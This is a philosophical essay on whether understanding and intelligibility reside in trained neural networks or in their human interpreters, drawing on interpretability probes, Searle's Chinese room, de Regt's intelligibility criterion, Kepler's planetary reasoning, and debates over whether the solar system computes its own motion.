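# Whether insight and intelligibility belong to a trained system or to the people who study it

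## What understanding, insight and intelligibility mean, and where they might be located

The planets travel around the sun in very nearly elliptical orbits. Astronomers discovered this and can explain it, and nobody thinks the planets themselves understand it.

The same puzzle is harder to settle for an artificial neural network. A network is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which an automatic procedure sets by improving the function's performance on some task. Researchers sometimes find orderly structure in a trained network that no programmer put there, and people can learn things they did not know from its outputs. It is an open question whether the network understands its subject, whether only the people studying it do, or whether understanding is a relation between a system and its users. Philosophers were arguing about most of this decades ago, when the systems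 were programs written by hand, and much of what they said also applies to neural networks.

### Four claims that are easily run together

Someone who says that there is understanding "in" a network might mean any of the following:

- A structure is present in the system.
- The system uses that structure, so that its behaviour would change if the structure were different.
- The system understands whatever the structure is about.
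- An observer comes to understand something by studying the system.

A system can contain information it does not use, and it may use information without understanding it. The growth rings of a tree record wet and dry years, so a climatologist can learn about old droughts from them, but the tree does not use this record. In a thermostat, a metal strip bends with the temperature of the room and switches the heating on and off. If the strip jams, the heating goes wrong, so the thermostat does use the information in the strip's bending. Whether it also has any understanding of temperature is a separate question. The computer scientist John McCarthy wrote in 1979 that machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs. The philosopher John Searle replied in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that any theory with that consequence is refuted by it.

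*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) treats structure as compressibility. A system has structure to the extent that a short description can replace a long list of observations. For example, one equation and a starting position will reproduce every later position of an ideal pendulum. A planet's path also has plenty of structure by this standard, so the presence of structure alone does little to settle whether insight and intelligibility belong to a system or to the people who study it.

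A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence encoded as numbers, into an output through a long series of simple operations such as multiplication and addition. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights. They typically start out random, and the first outputs are useless. The training program measures how far each output is from the desired one, works out whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would have reduced the error, and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that helps. It repeats this procedure, called gradient descent, over a very large number of examples. People choose the examples, the measure of error and the general layout of the network, but nobody writes down the method by which the finished network reaches its answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe networks as grown rather than built, and point out that, as a result, researchers can read every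 number in a network and still not know how it does what it does.

Researchers therefore have to investigate, and one tool is the probe, a small separate model trained to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations. Activations are the intermediate results the network computes for a given input, and they are available as long lists of numbers. To find out whether a language model registers the tense of a sentence, researchers run several thousand sentences of known tense through it, record the activations, and fit a simple formula that predicts the tense from the activations. They then test the formula on new sentences. If it predicts their tense well, the activations contain information about tense in an easily readable form. The probe has to be simple because a powerful one might itself work out the tense from raw traces of the words, and its success would then reveal little about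 the network.

Even a very accurate probe may be reading information that the network doesn't use in its later steps. To test whether the network uses it, researchers pause the computation partway, alter the activations so that the probe's reading changes from "present" to "past", let the remaining steps run, and check whether the output changes as they predicted, say from "walks" to "walked". If it does, and little else changes, that is good evidence that the altered activity was helping to produce the output. Researchers can do this at any point in a network, as precisely as they like, and can repeat the experiment exactly.

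An intervention can also help separate two explanations that predict the same outputs. A printed multiplication table and a clerk doing long multiplication agree on every product in the table, but only the clerk calculates them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation of a network behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful only if its intermediate steps also match the network's own. Even if a network passed every test of this kind, a philosopher could still deny that it understands tense, or anything else, because that depends on what understanding is.

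### Understanding, insight and intelligibility

Understanding means grasping how things are connected well enough to explain them, draw inferences about them and handle new cases. It differs from knowing isolated facts. *Understanding* (2021), a survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes an example from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard. Someone who learns from a reliable source that the moon's pull causes the tides knows why the tides rise and fall, but will probably keep asking questions because she does not yet see how the moon's pull produces them.

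Many philosophers describe understanding as an ability. A car mechanic who understands engines can make sense of one she has never seen before and anticipate how changing one part will affect the others. Alison Hills uses the term "cognitive control" for the ability to work with the relation between two claims and draw a variety of inferences from it. Someone relying on testimony might only be able to repeat that one claim holds because of the other. Other philosophers doubt that these abilities are distinctive. Kareem Khalifa calls them "especially unspecial", since scientists exercise them whenever they test one explanation against another. This objection brings understanding closer to ordinary knowledge, but leaves open what sort of thing can have either.

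In *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, Strevens (2024) distinguishes having a correct explanation from grasping it, which matters a good deal for machines. He holds that understanding requires both, and treats grasp as the ability to recognise instances of the things that figure in the explanation. A student who has memorised the textbook account of the tides has a correct explanation, and in a way so does the textbook, but on his view that alone is not enough for either to understand the tides.

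Insight is coming to grasp the idea that makes sense of a problem or a body of facts. People also use the word for the idea itself, as when they say that a proof contains an insight that a reader missed. Insight often comes with an "aha!" feeling, but the feeling is a poor guide to whether someone has understood. The philosopher of science Henk de Regt has argued that a feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding, and the psychologist Frank Keil has found that people easily fall into illusions of understanding. They think they know how a helicopter gets its lift or how the pedals drive a bicycle, and they are often badly wrong. A researcher who looks inside a network and feels that they understand it can make the same mistake.

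Something is intelligible to a person with given skills if that person can grasp it. The best-known account of intelligibility is in Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks's *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (2003). Slightly simplified, their criterion is that a theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculations.

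The same rule can be intelligible to one person and not to another. A seesaw balances when weight times distance from the pivot is the same on both sides. A father who has spent time in playgrounds sees without calculating that he must sit near the middle to balance his small daughter, and that her end will go up if she shuffles inward. Another person might know the rule and be quick at arithmetic, but have no feel for it. She can work out that an 80-kilogram adult must sit half a metre from the pivot to balance a 20-kilogram child sitting two metres out, but until she has done the sum she has no idea which way the board will tip. The rule may become intelligible to her too after an afternoon's practice, or with a good diagram.

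This makes intelligibility relative to a user but not a matter of opinion, since anyone can test whether the father foresees the right movements. It also allows standards to differ between communities and change over time. Lord Kelvin thought the test of understanding something in physics was whether one could make a mechanical model of it, and Erwin Schrödinger wanted theories that one could visualise. On de Regt's reading of the history, mechanical models and visualisation helped some physicists in some periods, while others did without them. De Regt writes in *Scientific Understanding and Epistemic Values* that theories are intelligible if scientists have the skills to use them fruitfully.

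De Regt then defines understanding a phenomenon as having an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the evidence and is internally consistent. He does not require the explanation to be true, and defends this in *Scientific understanding* (De Regt, 2015) by arguing that scientists achieve understanding with idealised and even fictional models. A review of his later book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews challenges this omission. A just-so story, made up to fit what has already happened, seems able to meet all three conditions, yet few people would say it provides understanding. The reviewer also notes that De Regt's criterion for intelligibility is only a sufficient condition, so a theory that fails it might still be intelligible in some other way.

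The criterion does at least explain why prediction alone doesn't satisfy scientists. Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the outcome of every particle physics experiment and every chemical reaction. It would transform technology, but scientists would still want to know how the predictions come about, and to develop a sense of what to expect in a new situation without consulting the oracle each time.

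### The Chinese room, and meaning that comes from outside

Searle gave the classic argument against attributing understanding to a program. He was responding to work by Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose software answered questions about short stories. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out of the restaurant without paying. Schank's machines could answer questions such as whether the man ate the hamburger, although this is never stated in the story. Supporters of what Searle called strong AI held that a machine with the right program literally understands the story.

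Searle, who knows no Chinese, asks us to imagine him alone in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. Following the rules, he matches symbols by their shapes alone and hands some back out. He doesn't know that the people outside regard what they send in as a story with questions, and what he returns as answers, which are as good as a native speaker's. He does everything a computer running the program would do and understands nothing of the story, so the computer has nothing, in running the program, that he lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the reasoning in two premises. The first is that if strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that any system would come to understand Chinese by running. The second is that Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese. The conclusion is that strong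 AI is false.

Searle denied that anything understands solely because it runs a certain program. This conclusion is narrower than the usual summary, which is that only people can understand. Searle thought that brains are machines that understand, and he allowed that Martians with a different chemistry might understand too, as might an artefact that reproduced the relevant causal powers of a brain. In practice, though, his conclusion does imply that the understanding of an ordinary computer's output belongs to people.

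The thought experiment relies on a distinction between original and derived meaning. The ink marks in a book are about restaurants only because people read them that way, so their meaning is derived. A person's thought about a restaurant, on Searle's view, is about a restaurant whether or not anyone interprets it. He thought computers were like the book in this respect. Any meaning their states appear to have is, he wrote, "solely in the minds of those who program them and those who use them". He applied this to information as well. The Chinese symbols carry no information for the man in the room, and if interpreters outside can treat the symbols as information, they can treat the contents of his stomach that way too.

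Daniel Dennett rejected the distinction, holding that all meaning is derived, in people as much as in machines. On his view, describing something as having beliefs is a way of predicting what it will do, and the description reports no further inner fact. Others accept original meaning but trace it to causal links with the world or, as Fred Dretske did, to a history of natural selection or learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* observes that Dretske's version would apparently allow artificial systems that learn to have original meaning. A trained network may have the kind of history he required, which Schank's hand-written program lacked.

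### Understanding in the system as a whole

Many critics grant that the man in the room understands no Chinese but deny that this settles whether the whole system does. According to this argument, known as the systems reply, the man is only one part of the system that answers the questions, along with the rule book, the stored symbols and the scratch paper. Paul and Patricia Churchland agreed with Searle that his particular room understood nothing, but they objected to inferring this from the man's lack of understanding, since a brain understands English even though none of its neurons do.

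Searle answers by putting the entire system inside the man. The man memorises the rules and the symbols and does every step in his head, so he no longer needs the room. He still doesn't know that a certain Chinese word refers to hamburgers. Searle argues that if the man doesn't understand, neither does the system, because it is only a part of him.

David Cole and Ned Block replied that memorising the rules would produce something more like two people in one head. Cole pointed out that if the people outside asked, in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers would not be Searle's, because his memories and opinions would play no part in producing them. If anybody understands Chinese in this situation, it is somebody whose beliefs come from the program and its database, and Searle's own failure to understand is not evidence about whether that somebody does.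 Defenders of this version, called the virtual mind reply, say that the running system creates a mind that is identical with neither the man nor the hardware.

Searle had anticipated something close to this. He thought that a Chinese-speaking "subsystem" in the man would have only the rule that one squiggle follows another, whereas the English-speaking subsystem knows that the story is about a restaurant. He added that the only reason to believe in a Chinese understander is that the right answers come out, and whether right answers are enough is what is in dispute. He has a point. The systems reply, if it works, blocks the inference from the man's lack of understanding to the system's, but it gives no positive reason to think that the system understands.

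A defender can look for that ground in accounts of understanding as an ability. If understanding engines means being able to explain them, infer what a change would do and deal with unfamiliar ones, then a system that can do all this understands them, whatever its parts are like. The philosophers who developed these accounts were writing about people, and they described the abilities in words like "grasping" and "seeing" that assume a mind. Dropping that assumption leaves a test that a machine could in principle pass. Searle stipulates that his Chinese room can answer whatever a native speaker could, so on a purely ability-based account it understands Chinese. Searle would treat that result as a refutation of the account. Others accept it as a surprising truth, because the room is so far from ordinary experience that intuition is no guide to it.

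On an ability account, whether a system understands depends on which abilities it has and how far they extend, so a system can predict successfully without understanding. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, notes that a predictive model generally works on a problem, data format and measure of success that people have fixed, and does not necessarily frame explanatory hypotheses or revise its own concepts. He distinguishes such models from integrated systems that propose hypotheses, test them and update their beliefs based on the results.

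As late as 2001, a critic could dismiss the Chinese room as science fiction because no program came close to the conversation it requires. That objection no longer holds now that there are language models, but the dispute continues. *Large Language Models and the Turing Test* (Rapaport, 2025) describes a split among people who believe that these models have passed Alan Turing's test, in which a machine has to pass for human in written conversation. Some infer that the models think, while others agree with the Chinese room argument that a program could pass without understanding anything.

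### Understanding as a relation

De Regt and Dieks's criterion suggests that intelligibility belongs neither to the trained system alone nor to the people who study it alone. Whether a theory is intelligible depends on the theory, on how someone presents it, and on what its users can do. If the same is true of trained networks, then asking whether a network is intelligible is incomplete unless we say who is trying to understand it.

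The philosopher John Greco distinguishes the object of understanding, which is the thing understood, from its vehicle, which is the thing we understand it through. A good map of Manhattan is normally a vehicle that a visitor uses to understand how the streets are laid out, but a designer can make the map itself the object and study its colours and lettering. People can likewise try to understand a trained network itself, or use it to understand something else, such as proteins or chess. Success in one does not guarantee success in the other. An engineer might work out a network's internal method in detail and learn nothing new about proteins, and a biologist might draw a fruitful idea from its outputs without knowing how it works.

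Krenn and colleagues similarly divide the scientific uses of computers into three roles. A computer can be a microscope that shows what experiments cannot reach, or a muse whose surprising results prompt new ideas. In both roles, people turn the results into understanding. In the third role, the computer is an agent that itself applies an idea to new phenomena, but in 2022 Krenn and colleagues had found no example of one.

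Researchers disagree about how much of the relation depends on what is already in the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a network which generalises to unseen cases already contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour, and that the researcher's task is to extract it. They call their hope that people will be able to grasp this explanation the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and they acknowledge that it is a conjecture. It could be false for some networks, or true only for experts with years of training. If Strevens is right that possessing an explanation is not enough for grasping it, a network could contain a correct explanation that neither it nor anyone else has understood.

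A relational view does not automatically favour people. The criterion refers to scientists and what they can recognise, but its wording does not require the scientist to be human. Krenn and colleagues chose it partly because one can apply it by looking at results, without first inspecting how the understander works. A machine that could foresee a theory's characteristic consequences without running the full calculation might therefore qualify as a user, although it is far from clear what "without exact calculation" would mean for something that only calculates.

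### Where consciousness comes in

Researchers can settle whether a structure is present in a system, and whether the system uses it, without taking any view about consciousness. But whether the system can be said to understand depends a great deal on one's view of consciousness.

Searle's 1980 paper was about understanding and intentionality, the philosophers' term for a mental state's being about something. He later tied both to consciousness. By 2010 he was presenting the argument as showing that running a program is not enough for "consciousness or intentionality", and he held that a state with original meaning must at least be capable of becoming conscious. If he is right, no list of abilities can show that a system understands, because a system might have all of them and experience nothing. Defenders of the systems reply would then need a reason to think the system is conscious, and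 probes and interventions don't provide one by themselves.

If understanding does not require consciousness, the ability accounts can be complete without it, and the Chinese room argument loses some of its force. The man in the room reports that he finds no understanding in himself. Larry Hauser has objected that the man might understand Chinese without being aware of it, so his report does not prove that he lacks understanding. Searle would still have his claim that manipulating symbols by their shape is never enough for meaning, which does not mention experience. But he would have to defend it against causal and historical theories of meaning with less support from the man's experience.

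Critics of the link between understanding and consciousness also argue from evolution. If a creature that merely processes information could always behave just like one that truly understands, natural selection could not have favoured true understanding over the imitation, and its existence becomes hard to explain. Searle's side can reply that this puzzle applies to the origin of consciousness in general, yet people plainly are conscious.

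The relational answer mostly avoids the question of consciousness as long as the user is a person. The father at the seesaw is conscious, but the rule is intelligible to him because he can tell which end will go up. If a machine takes his place, the old disagreement returns. People who think recognising a consequence is something a system does will count the machine's correct forecasts as recognition, while those who think recognition has to include an experience will ask whether the machine has experiences.

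## Planets whose orbits are ellipses

Planets are a useful first case because hardly anyone today thinks they understand anything. A feature that a trained network shares with a planet therefore can't be enough to show that the network understands. Identifying the shared features is harder than it looks, because on one respectable definition of computing, the solar system computes the laws of motion.

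### What the planet does and what the astronomer adds

The sun's gravity accelerates Mars towards the sun at a rate of

GM / r²

where r is the distance between them, M is the sun's mass and G is a constant of nature. The formula contains nothing about where Mars has been or where it is going. When Mars is closest to the sun, the pull changes its velocity by about 3.1 millimetres per second every second, and when it is farthest away, by about 2.1. Mars is meanwhile moving sideways at about 24 kilometres per second, so the pull bends its path without bringing it down into the sun. A moment later Mars is in a slightly different place, the acceleration has a slightly different size and direction, and the path bends a little more.

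The ellipse describes the whole path at once:

r = a(1 − e²) / (1 + e cos θ)

Here a is half the long axis of the ellipse, and θ is the angle Mars has travelled around the sun since its closest approach. The eccentricity, e, is zero for a circle and larger for longer, thinner ellipses. For Mars, a is about 1.524 astronomical units (one unit is roughly the average distance from Earth to the sun) and e is about 0.093, so the numerator is 1.511. At closest approach θ is zero, its cosine is 1, and the distance is 1.511 / 1.093, or about 1.38 units. On the opposite side the cosine is −1 and the distance is 1.511 / 0.907, or about 1.67 units. The sun is about 0.14 units from the centre of the ellipse, and there is nothing at the centre.

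This formula gives the shape of the path but no timetable. Johannes Kepler, who discovered the ellipse, also found that the line from the sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, so a planet moves faster when it is nearer the sun. To find Mars on a given date, an astronomer can use an equation that follows from this rule:

m = E − e sin E

The quantity m is the fraction of the orbital period that has passed since closest approach, written as an angle, and E is an auxiliary angle at the centre of the ellipse. E appears twice in the equation, once inside a sine, so people usually find it by guessing and then correcting the guess. After a quarter of the period, m is 90 degrees, E is about 95.3 degrees, and Mars has gone about 101 degrees around the sun.

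In an article quoted in *Kepler's Differential Equations* (Holder, 2011), Albert Einstein distinguished the two kinds of description. Kepler's laws describe the motion as a whole, Einstein wrote, but do not show how one state of motion gives rise to the next. He thought that only a law describing motion from moment to moment could satisfy a modern physicist's need for causes, and he credited Newton with the idea. Holder argues that Kepler deserves some of the credit, because Kepler also described how a planet's distance changes over each small piece of its path.

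The law of gravity also allows orbits that are not ellipses. If Mars were moving faster than about 34 kilometres per second at its average distance from the sun, it would leave the solar system on an open curve. Even at its actual speed, Mars would follow a perfect ellipse only if it and the sun were alone. Jupiter and the other planets also pull on it, so its path is only nearly an ellipse, and the long axis slowly rotates over the centuries. To predict its position accurately, astronomers use a computer to add up all the pulls and calculate the motion in small steps. The ellipse is the astronomers' simplification, but it is a very good one because the planet's actual path is so close to it.

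Kepler took years to find that Mars moves in an ellipse. Using the astronomer Tycho Brahe's observations, he first tried an egg-shaped oval. If the radius of the orbit is 100,000, that oval lies 858 inside a circle at the sides, but to fit the observations the gap had to be about half that, around 430. Then he came across the number 100,429 in a trigonometrical calculation. It is the distance from the sun to a planet at the side of the orbit, if the orbit is a circle with the sun off-centre. Kepler saw that replacing this distance with 100,000 would give the orbit the right width, and that a similar replacement would work at every other point. He wrote that it was like waking from a dream. This was an insight in the ordinary sense, and it was Kepler's, although Mars had been following the same kind of path since long before there were people.

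### Kepler on whether a planet needs a mind

Kepler did not think it obvious that planets lack minds. In the Aristotelian tradition, intelligences moved the solid spheres that carried the planets, but Brahe had recently rejected those spheres. So in *Astronomia nova* (1609), parts of which Holder translates, Kepler asked what keeps a planet on its course.

Kepler separated a planet's motion around the sun from its motion towards and away from the sun. He attributed the first to a power that spreads out from the rotating sun and carries the planets with it. According to *An "Immaterial Species"*, on the website Kepler's Discovery, he compared this power with light and magnetism. The second motion puzzled him more, and he considered whether each planet might have a mind that steers it.

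Such a mind would need something to steer by. Kepler thought it absurd that a planet could keep a fixed distance from the centre of its orbit, since no body marks that point. The distance to the sun is no easier to measure directly, because the space in between contains no landmarks. The only sign he found was the apparent width of the sun, which grows as the planet approaches. He estimated this width at about 20 arcminutes (a third of a degree) from Mars and 3 from Saturn, and expected readers to object that nothing could navigate by such small changes. He replied that the limitation was in human senses. He also denied that the planets would need eyes, arguing that nobody knows how many kinds of sense exist in nature.

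Later in the book, when Kepler had the ellipse, he could say exactly what the planet would have to do. The apparent width of the sun is proportional to 1/r, which for an ellipse is proportional to 1 + e cos θ. A mind that could sense the angle θ would have a simple rule for how wide the sun should look. The planet, the sun and a star in the direction of the long axis define that angle, so Kepler thought a planet could sense it. The angle E from the timetable equation gives a simpler rule for the distance, but he ruled it out because it is an angle at the centre of the ellipse, where there is no body.

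Kepler preferred to explain a planet's changing distance from the sun by a physical cause rather than a mind. He first imagined a boatman in a circular current who slowly turns his oar, so that the current pushes the boat inwards on one half of the circuit and outwards on the other. But the oar would have to turn once for every two circuits, and planets have nothing that corresponds to an oar. He then suggested that planets are huge magnets, as William Gilbert had recently argued the Earth is. If the sun attracts one pole of the planet and repels the other, and the planet's magnetic axis always points in the same direction in space, both poles are equally far from the sun at the nearest and farthest points of the orbit, and the effects cancel. Between these points, the planet moves in on the side of the orbit where the attracted pole is nearer the sun, and moves out on the other side.

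He also checked the numbers. He reasoned from the way a pair of scales balances that the strength of the pull should vary as the sine of the angle, and he added up the sines one degree at a time to find its total effect. For the first 30 degrees this gave a movement of 13,691, against the 13,397 that the observations required, on a scale where the first 90 degrees give 100,000. The agreement was close enough for him, but he still had doubts. The Earth's axis points the wrong way for the theory, and because the Earth spins every day, no other line through it keeps a fixed direction. He wrote that if no magnetic force could produce the motion, one would have to attribute it to a mind after all.

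Even so, Kepler gave two reasons for thinking that a mind would not help much. First, a mind would need a force to move the planet's body, most likely magnetism. But if magnetic forces are enough to move the planet, he asked, "what is the direction of a mind needed for?" The second reason was mathematical. The planet's approach strengthens the force that causes the approach, so a mind setting the course would need to know the result before it could work out the cause. It would have to use trial and error, much as astronomers do with the timetable equation, and Kepler doubted that God would have arranged things that way.

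The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Johannes Kepler* describes how Kepler's position became firmer. In notes he added in 1621 to his first major book, he proposed replacing the word "soul" with "force" in the account of planetary motion. In his later textbook, he took the fact that orbits are ellipses and not circles as evidence that a natural power is at work. But he still supposed that the sun has a soul that keeps it rotating, and that the planets have something similar that makes them spin.

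Physicists have since replaced Kepler's magnets with gravity. His argument that a mind would be unnecessary doesn't depend on the magnets, but it proves less than it seems to. Neurons also obey the laws of physics, so if a complete physical explanation ruled out a mind, people wouldn't have minds either. His question about what a planet could sense and use is better. In a brain, some cells respond to light and others respond to those cells, so a physiologist can point to the process that registers the width of the sun. Mars has no such process. Gravity acts on the whole planet directly, and Mars would move the same way if the sun gave no light.

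### Rules that fit and rules that guide

The philosopher W. V. Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, distinguishes rules that fit behaviour from rules that guide it. A rule fits if it describes the behaviour truly, as an equation describes a planet's orbit. It guides only if it helps to cause the behaviour, as when someone works from an equation. In Quine's view, this means that the person knows the rule and can state it.

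Quine imagines two systems of English grammar, an old-fashioned one based on Latin and a more streamlined one by the Danish linguist Otto Jespersen. Their rules differ but allow exactly the same sentences. Boys at one Danish school learn English by the Latin-style system and boys at another by Jespersen's, and they all end up speaking alike. Both systems fit what every boy says, but each guides only the boys who learned it. Both also fit the speech of native speakers, without guiding them. Quine says that falling bodies obey the law of falling bodies in this weak sense of fitting.

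More than one set of rules also fits the planets. An astronomer can use the acceleration formula and work forward from moment to moment. She can also use the principle of least action, comparing whole routes between two points and picking one by a quantity calculated along each. Both methods give the same orbits. A Danish boy's teacher could tell us which grammar is guiding him, but there is no corresponding fact about which method guides Mars.

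The sun's pull causes Mars to move as it does, and the law of gravity describes that pull but does not guide the planet. When a schoolboy corrects his own sentence, one of the causes is the rule itself, as he learned and remembers it. He can also misapply the rule, whereas a planet cannot misapply a law. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path in the nineteenth century, astronomers inferred that they had left something out of the calculation, not that the planet had made an error, and in 1846 they found Neptune.

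Quine's main disagreement was with the linguist Noam Chomsky, who held that native speakers are guided by grammatical rules they cannot state. Quine asked what evidence could show that a speaker was unconsciously using one grammar and not another that allows the same sentences. Since both grammars allow the same sentences, the evidence would have to go beyond which sentences the speaker accepts. It might include which inferences, or which ways of transforming a sentence, the speaker finds natural. Quine said linguists should explain what such evidence would be, though he did not say it was impossible.

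Trained networks tend to belong in this disputed middle ground. Many cannot state any rule, so by Quine's strict standard nothing guides them. But one can accept his point about cause and effect without his demand that the rule-follower be able to recite the rule. Researchers can intervene on a network's activations, which can provide a kind of evidence that Quine could not have had about a native speaker. No such experiment is possible with a planet, because it has no stored rule to alter.

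The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus applied a similar distinction to artificial intelligence in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He writes of the planets, "They are not solving differential equations as they swing around the sun." A differential equation describes how something changes from moment to moment, as the acceleration formula does. Dreyfus adds that planets follow no rules at all, but their behaviour is lawful, and people understand it by finding equations that express it.

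Dreyfus makes the remark at the start of a chapter criticising an assumption, and he uses it to explain what the assumption is. Some researchers believed that people think by unconsciously following rules that could be written into a program. Others believed only that rules could describe all orderly human behaviour, and that a computer could use those rules to reproduce it. The example of the planets shows that one can hold the weaker belief without the stronger one, since an equation can describe a planet's motion perfectly even though the planet doesn't use it.

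Dreyfus's next example is a cyclist. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi worked out that a cyclist stays upright by weaving along a series of curves, and that for a given tilt the sharpness of each curve should be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Cyclists don't know this, and Polanyi noted that anyone who tried to ride by the formula would fall off, because it leaves out too much. Dreyfus saw no reason to suppose that cyclists follow it unconsciously either. In his terms, the rule states what a good rider achieves but doesn't explain how. The cyclist is a closer parallel to a trained network than the planet is, because he has learned something and there is a real question about what goes on inside him.

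Dreyfus also argued that no digital computer could handle ordinary language, where people easily make sense of odd remarks such as "The idea is in the pen" in a conversation about promising writers. That part of the book now looks wrong, because language models routinely handle such remarks, but the point about planets does not depend on it.

He also considered the reply that a person is a kind of computer, because a person is a physical system and equations describe all physical systems. He objected that planes and boats would then be computers too. He thought this was obviously wrong, but some philosophers have since defended a very similar view.

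### Whether the solar system computes its own motion

People ordinarily say that laptops compute and planets do not, but it has proved difficult to say why. Shagrir (2022) opens *The Nature of Physical Computation* with the question of what distinguishes laptops and nervous systems from stomachs, hurricanes and rocks. According to the counterfactual account, one of the simplest answers, a system computes a function if its physical states correspond to the function's inputs and outputs, and would have done so whatever the input had been.

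More exactly, let f be the function and let M be a mapping that translates physical states into the numbers or symbols that f works on. The system computes f if, for every possible input state i, putting the system into i would reliably lead it to the state

M⁻¹(f(M(i)))

The system has to end up in the physical state found by translating its starting state into numbers, applying the function, and translating the answer back. A pocket calculator passes this test for addition because its keys and display correspond to numbers, and whichever two numbers one enters, the display shows their sum.

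The solar system also passes this test, as the philosophers Campbell and Yang explain in *Does the Solar System Compute the Laws of Motion?* (2019). Let M turn the positions, velocities and masses of the sun and planets into numbers. Let f be the calculation that turns those numbers into the corresponding numbers for a month later. However the planets were arranged at the start, f would give their positions a month later. Nobody can rearrange the planets to check, so Campbell and Yang imagine God's hand doing it. They point out that a laptop would still have its abilities on a world where the only intelligent creatures were ants too weak to press the keys.

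The same reasoning applies to any system that obeys deterministic laws, so on this account every such system computes some function. This claim is much weaker than the one philosophers have made about a wall, that every object computes everything, because here the mapping has to work for all inputs, not just for what actually happened.

Many philosophers have taken the result as a reason to reject the counterfactual account. One objection is that calling the solar system a computer adds nothing to an ordinary causal explanation. Campbell and Yang answer that this is not a problem, since talk of computing is shorthand for talk about how a system's causes are organised. Another objection is that the account conflicts with what people mean by "compute". Campbell and Yang agree, but they want a technical notion of the computing a brain would have to do if thinking is a form of computation, and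 the everyday word might be a poor guide to that.

Campbell and Yang also reject two rival accounts of computation that would exclude the planets. Oron Shagrir proposes that a physical system computes only if someone with a mind interprets it as computing. This would place computation partly in the observer and make any attempt to explain minds by computation circular. Gualtiero Piccinini requires the system to have a function in the sense of a purpose, as a heart has the function of pumping blood. The solar system has no purpose, so it would not count, but a trained network plausibly would. Campbell and Yang doubt that anyone has a satisfactory theory of such purposes.

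### Copeland's demand for an algorithm

The philosopher Jack Copeland tried to define computation in a way that excludes the planets but has fewer drawbacks. In *What is computation?* (1996), he defines computing as executing an algorithm. Besides turning the right inputs into the right outputs, a system must have an architecture, meaning a set of parts and basic operations, and an algorithm, meaning a procedure that uses those operations to get from input to output.

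Connecting this abstract machine with a physical object requires a labelling scheme. The scheme specifies which parts of the object carry labels and how to tell which label a part carries at any time. In a digital computer, a low voltage at a given point might carry the label 0 and a high voltage the label 1. Copeland requires the scheme to be honest, which for him involves two conditions. Nobody may invent it after the event to fit what the object did, and it must also give the right results for inputs the object did not receive.

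A computer can calculate an orbit by storing numbers as rows of binary digits and shifting the digits one place to the right at certain steps. Copeland thought it ludicrous to suppose the solar system contains rows of digits and shifts them. He concluded that anyone who still wanted to say the solar system computes its motion must describe its architecture and the algorithm it runs.

Campbell and Yang address the challenge with a very simple abstract machine, a type of cellular automaton. It is a ring of cells, each containing a 0 or a 1, and a table of rules determines what every cell will contain at the next step. In the standard version, a cell's next value depends only on that cell and its two neighbours. Campbell and Yang let it depend on the entire ring, and they add one permanently marked cell so that the other cells can be told apart.

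The labels come from imaginary rulers laid across the solar system. Each ruler has alternating positive and negative stretches, which are half as long on each successive ruler. If a planet is in a positive stretch, the cell for that ruler contains a 1, and otherwise a 0. With three rulers for each of two directions, the Earth's position might be written as 110000. If its next position is 011000, the rules must turn the first row into the second. Six cells can form 64 rows, so the complete table needs 384 entries, one for each cell in each row. More rulers add precision, and further sets of rulers can record velocities, masses and the positions of the other planets.

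The ring is this machine's architecture, and the table is its algorithm. Astronomers can draw up the table in advance because they can predict how planets will move, and the table also covers arrangements of the planets that never occur. Campbell and Yang conclude that the labelling scheme is honest by Copeland's own standards, and that the solar system therefore computes its motion on his account too.

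They consider two replies Copeland could make. The first is that nothing in the solar system corresponds to the marked cell. They answer that the cell never changes, so any permanent fact can correspond to it, such as the fact that the solar system has a centre of gravity. The second is that the automaton could have had a different table, perhaps one for playing chess, whereas nobody could reprogram the planets. They answer that his definition doesn't require a system to be reprogrammable, and that changing the definition wouldn't help, because the line between a machine's fixed design and its program is a matter of convention. If a switch must always stay off, the engineers can weld it, padlock it or put a "do not touch" sign on it. One can likewise treat the table as a fixed part of an automaton that only simulates the solar system.

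Their automaton fits the wording of Copeland's definition better than its intent. A table that lists the next state for every possible state is closer to the printed multiplication table than to the clerk. Copeland presumably wanted to know the steps by which the solar system reaches its next position, and the automaton's table has no steps between one listed state and the next. But if he meant to exclude such tables, he would have to state that in the definition.

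Rounding is a more serious difficulty. With any finite number of rulers, slightly different positions will get the same row of digits. Two such positions can lead to different rows later on, and then no table will be right in both cases. Adding rulers makes this rarer but doesn't eliminate it. Electronic computers also round, since real voltages vary continuously. Dreyfus quotes Alan Turing's remark that a switch being always definitely on or off is only a convenient fiction. The fiction is safe because engineers design circuits to push a slightly low or high voltage back to its proper level at each step, so small differences disappear. Nothing in the solar system pushes a planet back to the middle of its stretch of ruler. Planets and digital computers differ physically in this respect, and Campbell and Yang have shown at most that the automaton tracks the planets to a good approximation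 for a limited time.

They could drop the automaton and keep their conclusion, because the counterfactual account does not require digits. They accept that account and all its consequences, including that the solar system computes.

### Whether computing a function would be understanding it

Campbell and Yang do not think the solar system understands anything. In their view, brains have minds because of the particular functions they compute, and planets compute very different ones. Searle would have agreed about the planets, but because he held that running a program is never enough for understanding. So people who disagree about whether thinking is computation can agree that a system may compute the laws of motion without understanding them.

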